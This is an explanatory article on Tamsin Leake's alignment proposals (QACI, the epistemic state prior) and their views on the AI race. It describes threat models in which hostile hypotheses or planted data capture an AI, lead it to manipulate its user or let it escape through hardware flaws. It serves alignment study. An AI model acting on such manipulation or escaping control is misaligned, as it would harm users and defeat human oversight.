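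This requirement is too weak on its own, because g could scramble the rest of the world in a way that f can undo. Leake and Persson therefore give more weight to pairs of programs that are simple and fast, and whose altered worlds share much of their past with the original. Favouring simplicity also counts against any f that contains a copy of the blob, since a program with gigabytes of random data in its code is very complex. This weighting gives a definition of the "would have" that critics had asked about in February. Leake and Persson do not prove that it favours replacements a person would consider sensible, so the critic's worry about wrong mathematics remains.

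Two more blobs, μ₁ and μ₂, help identify the right universe and the right time. The makers produce μ₁ before the question, and μ₂ between the question and the AI's launch. These "observations" might include a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's code and a full explanation of QACI. A hypothesis counts only to the extent that the search finds all three blobs in it, in the right order.

Once the search has found q, the function γ replaces it with another question, q′, such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length. The formula then searches the altered world's future for an answer. The user might have about a week to write one, according to the dialogue, whereas Cindy had a day.

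Without a label, the search would return whatever string was easiest to find. The user's computer therefore attaches a signature to the answer's content, π, which according to the dialogue distinguishes a real answer from accidental data. The signature is a hash, a fixed-length code computed from π and q′ together. People must be able to compute it, but it must take too much computation for the AI or the search programs. Leake and Persson suggest a hash that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary ones. One reader saw no purpose in the cryptography and asked whether the post was "esoteric on purpose". The search also prefers the earliest matching moment, so that an AI built later can't easily fill the future with forged answers.

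Finally, the mathematics evaluates π as a formula, which yields a scoring function u if it is valid and is discarded if not. The formula can also call QACI again with a new question, as Cindy did, and these calls reuse the original location of q so that errors in finding it don't accumulate. Leake describes this as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. According to the dialogue, this wouldn't freeze one person's present opinions, because a reasonable user would ask for everyone to be able to reflect and change their minds, and would want only that principle fixed.

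### Why the AI weighs every hypothesis

The AI can't know which hypothesis is true, so the definition combines them. In simplified notation, with h for a hypothesis about the universe and the places of the blobs in it, the score of an action is

Score(a) = sum over all h of w(h) × u_h(a)

where w(h) is the weight of the hypothesis, taking in both its prior and how well the search finds the question and the observations, and u_h(a) is the average score that the answers found under h give to action a. Leake and Persson rescale the answers under each h so that a universe doesn't lose weight merely because its answer is hard to find.

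An invented example with two hypotheses shows why the AI doesn't simply trust the more likely one. Its numbers go outside the scheme's range of 0 to 1.

| | Probability | Score of action A | Score of action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.4 | −100 | 8 |
| Expected score | | −34 | 8.6 |

If the AI considered only hypothesis 1, the likelier one, it would choose A. But the expected score of A is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34, and the expected score of B is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6. Choosing B loses one point if hypothesis 1 is true, but avoids a disaster if it is false. Rescaling the scores so that −100 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1 gives about 0.60 for A and 0.99 for B, so the AI would still choose B.

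Averaging also gives influence to hypotheses in which the search has found the wrong thing. Leake distinguishes naive mistakes, such as a blob that arose by chance in a remote part of a universe, from adversarial ones, in which a hostile superintelligence has planted a blob to capture the AI. Leake hoped that the naive mistakes would behave like noise and that the good scoring functions would outweigh them. An adversary is harder to outweigh because all its scores would push in the same direction. In the example, a forged hypothesis 2 could block action A.

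The fixed range limits the damage, since a hypothesis with weight 0.4 can change a score by at most 0.4. That may still be enough to decide between two actions. Leake and Persson therefore considered replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining method by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor that is meant to stop scoring functions from gaining by threats, but they left the choice open.

The dialogue ends with a list of unsolved problems. Leake wanted someone with a better grasp of physics to check whether alien superintelligences could forge any blob, given the many branches of a quantum universe. Another problem is how to guard against someone launching an unaligned AI during the imagined week, a danger that a critic had raised in February. Ritsuko also says that she never did mathematics seriously before QACI and is doing it only because barely anyone else will.

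### Easier problems and weaker AI

A reader of the theory of change liked backchaining but wanted Orthogonal to try QACI on easier problems first. One suggestion was diamond maximisation, a standard exercise in specifying an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. It involves no human values, so it looks like a simpler test of whether anyone can give an AI a definite goal.

A member of Orthogonal, writing as "we", replied that maximising diamonds was harder than alignment because it required a definition of diamond that would survive any change in the AI's understanding of physics. QACI only has to locate a piece of data connected to a human, and it leaves the rest to the human. The member added that QACI would produce diamonds if the person answering the questions wanted them.

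This is a good reason not to choose diamonds, but a smaller test is still needed. In the dialogue, Leake introduces blob location using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Finding and replacing a short blob in a small grid would test the central definition without a superintelligence. Neither the dialogue nor the mathematical post reports such an experiment.

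The same reader also wanted an alignment method that worked at modest levels of capability, so that people could increase the AI's capability gradually and stop once it was strong enough to end the immediate danger. The member of Orthogonal replied that because QACI now scored actions, a weaker AI could return something less drastic than a plan to take control of the world, such as a textbook from the future or written advice on getting through the dangerous period. A stronger one might explain how to build a corrigible AI.

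A reader of the dialogue was still doubtful, thinking that an AI under so many constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it worked at all. They preferred something like a "friendly superhero", slightly cleverer than people and very kind, which would use biotechnology or computer security to end the danger and leave the remaining problems to humans. But they admitted that every plan they had seen for building one seemed doomed.

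Leake responds to the general worry about computing power, through Ritsuko, by saying that the AI never has to calculate the expression exactly. People can't compute the history of the universe either, but they can guess that Shinji is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the pope's uncle. An AI cleverer than people should guess at least as well, and it could ask people for help.

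That makes the scheme less absurd than it first looks, but it doesn't show that a weak AI could use it. Returning a textbook is a modest action, but the AI would still have to do the hard part, which is predicting which textbook a person would endorse after a long chain of imagined weeks. The reply about weaker systems also fits poorly with the theory of change it appeared under, where Leake had written that the AI must get out of human hands and improve itself to "unfathomable capabilities" to save the world.

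## Research and public views since late 2023

Around December 2023, Leake published two LessWrong essays about the race to build superintelligence. Leake later proposed a new kind of prior to deal with the influence of hostile hypotheses, a problem that the mathematics of QACI had left open. In forum comments, they also discussed whose wishes an AI should serve, how AI companies behave, and where people should donate.

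### Hostile programs in the prior

An AI that predicts a person has to start from a prior. The Solomonoff prior, a standard choice in theory, treats every computer program as a hypothesis. Like the prior in QACI, it favours shorter programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so one that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Some versions also penalise programs that take a long time to run.

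Theorists worry that this prior is "malign". A short program can compute an entire universe, and intelligent beings might evolve inside it. If they worked out that someone elsewhere was using the prior to make an important decision, they could make their universe output correct predictions for a while, then a false one that served their goals. Past evidence can't expose such a program, because until then it predicts as well as a program that stays accurate. Leake feared predictions that would lead the AI to manipulate its user or escape through a flaw in its hardware.

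One response is for the AI to pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind Kosoy and Appel's work, takes this approach to Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. Leake thought such an AI might never do anything. For example, if a helpful action scores 10 under 999 hypotheses and −1 under one, while doing nothing scores 0 under all of them, the AI does nothing.

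Leake warned that they might be misunderstanding the theory. A commenter thought they were, saying that Knightian uncertainty reflects the limits of the hypotheses anyone can write down and that the imagined adversary is mostly there to make the proofs work. Leake replied that this made no difference, because some hypothesis would still rule out any reasonable action. That is true if the AI considers almost every hypothesis. With a narrower set, the AI could still act, but someone would have to justify excluding the other hypotheses.

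### A prior over beliefs

Leake set up the problem as a chatbot. Every second, the program queries an idealised solver for the reply that scores best on a mathematical formula. Leake assumes that this solver exists and that it doesn't optimise for anything else, such as manipulating the reader.

Each hypothesis consists of the user's state at the start of the chat, p, and a rule, s, for how the user changes and what they type after each message. In simplified notation, the score of a possible reply a is

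Score(a) = sum over all p and s of w(p) × w(s) × M(p, s) × R(p, s, a)

where w is the prior weight. M is 1 if the hypothesis reproduces everything the user has typed so far, and 0 if it doesn't. R is 1 if the imagined user would eventually settle on reply a, and 0 otherwise. To settle on a reply, the imagined user works from the transcript through a chain of fresh copies, as in QACI. Every copy begins in state p, before the AI has sent any messages, so the AI gains little by winning the user over later.

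Leake's own version multiplies the terms, though Leake says adding them would also work. As written, the product is zero if even one hypothesis fails a test, so only the sum is usable.

According to Leake, the prior needs to contain a hypothesis that fits the conversation and would "cooperate back", meaning that if the AI gave the imagined user power, the imagined user would hand it to the real user. The prior doesn't need to contain an exact copy of the user. The danger is that hostile hypotheses outweigh the cooperative one before the AI has seen enough of the conversation to tell them apart.

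Leake's remedy is the epistemic state prior (ESP). An epistemic state is what a person believes and how confident they are in each belief. The AI weighs possible epistemic states instead of programs that might be producing the user's messages. Leake writes P(h, φ) for the probability that the user gives to statement φ after conversation h. The ESP treats φ as a piece of text, because a person can be sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and unsure of a hard theorem even if both are true.

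Suppose the user is 95% confident that the Moon is smaller than the Earth, 95% confident that the Earth is smaller than the Sun, and 99% confident that "smaller than" is transitive. The AI should infer that the user probably thinks the Moon is smaller than the Sun. For a perfectly consistent person, the probability would be at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.89. Leake claims only that the probability should be well above one half, since real people are not perfectly consistent.

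The prior combines a few strict rules with many looser ones. The probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 1. By default, the AI expects the user to be unsure about any given statement, to keep roughly the same beliefs from one second to the next, and to be roughly consistent. It also estimates how many bits of information the user's beliefs contain and how many bits they change by each second.

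Leake hoped this would exclude impostors, because a being that only pretends to be the user until it is time to attack should need a stranger and more complex set of beliefs than a person who has been sincere throughout. That is plausible, but Leake did not prove it and described the formulas as "mostly pseudomath". Leake also noticed that adding rules of logical inference, weighted by simplicity, might bring back the prior over programs that the proposal was meant to replace.

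The same commenter asked what would happen if the user's claims were wrong in some basic way that nobody noticed, or had little to do with the statements needed to describe reality. Leake's reply dealt only with worst-case reasoning. The question is serious because the new formula weighs p and s by the probability that the user would give them, so the AI relies on the user's beliefs about their own behaviour. In Leake's example, the user is 90% confident that they would repeat any text when asked. Most people could predict this, but few could predict what they would conclude about ethics after a thousand years of notes.

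### From QACI to ESP

Leake had also worked on QACI 2, a simpler version of QACI. It dropped the random data that marks the user's place in the world. Instead, the AI would identify its user as whatever was interacting with its computer. Leake once wrote that they might post it "somewhat soon", but later said that ESP had superseded it.

ESP in these comments almost certainly stands for "epistemic state prior". Leake's post introduced the abbreviation, and the chatbot in that post finds its user the way Leake described for QACI 2. In the comments, though, Leake lists ESP beside QACI as an attempt to write CEV in mathematics. A prior can't do that alone, so the name presumably covers the chatbot as well.

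Leake still wanted the AI's goal to be written in mathematics. When a reader suggested that an AI might use an English description to find QACI among its own concepts, Leake answered that an informal definition would let a superintelligence choose whichever values made its job easiest. People would also have to inspect the AI after it had formed the concept but before it began acting on the world, and Leake doubted that a powerful system would wait. Leake accepted that weaker AI might help write the formal version, but thought people had "barely tried" to do it by hand.

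### Whose wishes to extrapolate

QACI and ESP both extrapolate the wishes of one person or a small group. Leake considers this enough if those people want everyone's values to be satisfied, since fulfilling their wishes then means fulfilling everyone else's. When a reader asked in another thread why the AI shouldn't extrapolate humanity's wishes directly, Leake said that this was desirable, and that their own extrapolated wishes would lead to it without favouring Leake. Leake also accepted that a person can be consistently selfish, so the argument depends on choosing the right person.

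Leake raised the worry that some apparent idealists may have been pretending all along and that others may be sincere until power corrupts them. Leake's answer was that people inside CEV, unlike people in ordinary life, can use the process to design a better one that is more likely to preserve or recover the values they had just before CEV began. Many people would fail at this, but the plan needs only one person or group who would succeed, and Leake thought a few people at MIRI might. On this view, much of the technical problem becomes a search for someone smart, reasonable and steady in their values.

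This reply helps with a person who would regret becoming corrupt, but not with the pretender, who could use the same process to pursue the values they had been hiding. Nobody can test a candidate beforehand with the power they would have, so the smaller problem may still be hard.

Leake also suggested a rule for sharing the future if some AIs turn out to matter morally. Each being would get the influence it would have had if nobody had gained power by abuse. An AI that wanted paperclips could have some, but not as many as it could get by murdering people. The same rule would apply to a ruthless head of state.

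### Two essays on the race

In *we're all in this together*, Leake argues that almost everything about the future depends on whether people work out how to build an aligned superintelligence before they build an unaligned one. In Leake's view, an unaligned one would kill everyone, including the company heads who built it, while an aligned one would give everyone a utopia, with the head of OpenAI getting no better one than anybody else. Leake therefore considers money and power useful only for changing which of these happens. Leake thought there were perhaps five years left, and that the people in charge were mistaken rather than trying to kill everyone. The task was to explain the danger to them, since they had no real conflict of interest with anyone else.

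Several commenters doubted that mistakes can be separated so neatly from conflict. One said that many AI researchers were trying not to understand the risk, so their ignorance was a motivated choice. Another said that someone who slightly speeds up AI can reason like a traveller who won't give up a holiday because it has almost no effect on the climate. Leake replied that almost nobody who understood the choice would trade their life for a few years of wealth. This reply works better for company heads than for ordinary users, who can expect the same future whatever they do.

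The most direct objection was to the promised utopia. A commenter argued that an aligned AI does what its designers intend, and that throughout history most people's or governments' ideas of utopia would have been terrible for most others. They wanted to ban such AI internationally and pursue slower routes to greater intelligence, such as biotechnology or uploading. Another commenter replied that a country that banned AI would lose to one that didn't, provided the AI was controllable. The first commenter answered that a superpower worried enough to ban AI at home would also threaten force to stop others. Such threats would make the ban more credible but risk nuclear war.

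In the other essay, Leake considers how rivals could stop racing without trusting each other. In the essay's example, Alice and Bob run competing AI companies. Each would prefer to slow down but fears that the other will win and fill the universe with their own values. Leake's solution uses logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in other people's predictions of it. Leake proposes that both slow down and that the winner have their AI satisfy a mixture of both people's values. The weight given to each person's values depends on how often each would have launched an aligned AI and how likely both were to keep the bargain. Neither can cheat by faking good intentions, because the winner's superintelligence would detect it.

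To illustrate the bargain with invented numbers, suppose an AI has a 60% chance of being aligned if both companies slow down, 30% if only one races, and 10% if both race. A lone racer has a 90% chance of winning. If both race or both slow down, each is equally likely to win. The winner shares only if both slowed down. Each entry gives the expected share of the future for Alice, then Bob.

| | Bob slows down | Bob races |
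|---|---|---|
| Alice slows down | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.03, 0.27 |
| Alice races | 0.27, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Alice does better by doing whatever she expects Bob to do, whether that is slowing down or racing. Commenters made this objection in general terms, saying that the bargain can hold once both sides expect it to, but that decision theory doesn't give them a reason to expect it. One commenter also argued that people who reach the top of AI companies are probably used to manipulation and would be suspicious of a clever argument for slowing down. This commenter thought licences, whistleblower protection and compulsory outside testing were more likely to work.

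Leake acknowledged that the bargain offers nothing to a company head who is certain their AI will be aligned. Another reader thought the idea might take years to spread. In *All of Tamsin Leake's Comments + Replies*, Leake hoped that convincing only the current heads of the major AI companies might gain most of the extra time such an agreement could provide.

### Slowing AI and keeping quiet about it

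In spring 2023, Leake doubted that governance could gain more than a few years and feared that warnings would draw governments into the race. The essay about Alice and Bob is more favourable to outside pressure, noting that everyone else would benefit from forcing both companies to slow down, for example by regulation.

Leake went further in a later, undated comment, where they expected donations to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, to do more good per dollar than investments in the chip maker Nvidia. They thought this held even for selfish investors, who also want to stay alive, and for those who planned to donate their profits later. Leake gave no calculation and admitted they were not well informed about how much money such groups could use.

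By April 2024, Leake had also advised someone with $5,000 to give away. Leake thought people doing alignment research should probably spend the money on themselves, and others who understood AI well should choose an organisation rather than rely on a grantmaker. Leake's example of a harmful grant was the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI when OpenAI badly needed money. A critic replied that counting money spent on oneself as a donation would be an appalling norm in a field that already has too many conflicts of interest. Leake's advice may be right for some researchers, but researchers are poorly placed to judge whether it is right for them.

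Leake still feared that publicity would backfire, and warned in the same period that a frightening demonstration might lead companies and states to build powerful AI themselves, or to give up on safety and enjoy the profits. Leake has also argued that making AI assistants, insights about AI and tools for working with it widely available does more harm than good, because they help people building dangerous AI more than people trying to prevent it. Leake criticizes OpenAI mainly for turning its GPT models into a popular product, rather than for building them. When a commenter objected that the public would find out eventually, Leake agreed, but thought that delay still gave alignment researchers more time.

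These views are hard to combine with support for PauseAI, since a public campaign has to tell people that AI is powerful. They also fit poorly with Leake's low opinion of the leading AI companies, since keeping knowledge of AI from the public would leave much of it with the people working there. Leake wrote that the public underestimates how foolish these companies are, because people expect a corporation to serve at least its own interests, while these companies are endangering themselves along with everyone else. Leake attributed this to how easily people already working on AI can justify continuing.

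Leake gave little weight to whether current AI systems matter morally, reasoning that their status hardly affects the long-term outcome, since an aligned superintelligence would give itself whatever moral status people wanted it to have and an unaligned one would choose whatever suited its goal. This argument doesn't address whether people are mistreating today's systems.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

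Little dated public material is available for these years. In March 2026, Orthogonal was still seeking funding through its donation page, which listed Ashgro Inc as the organization's host. Most of the page's text came from the original announcement, which LessWrong's *agent foundations* page dates to 19 April 2023. There, Leake still called QACI the "foremost agenda for the moment" and repeated the 2023 forecast of rapid progress. The donation page reports no new results and doesn't mention ESP, so it is a poor guide to what Orthogonal was working on by then.

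In April 2024, Leake's forum profile listed Leake as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal. In September 2026, it mentioned only that Leake had unlisted some posts over exfohazards, with no announcement of a departure from Orthogonal. The profile doesn't identify the posts or give the date when Leake unlisted them, so the public record doesn't show how much of Leake's recent work is out of view.
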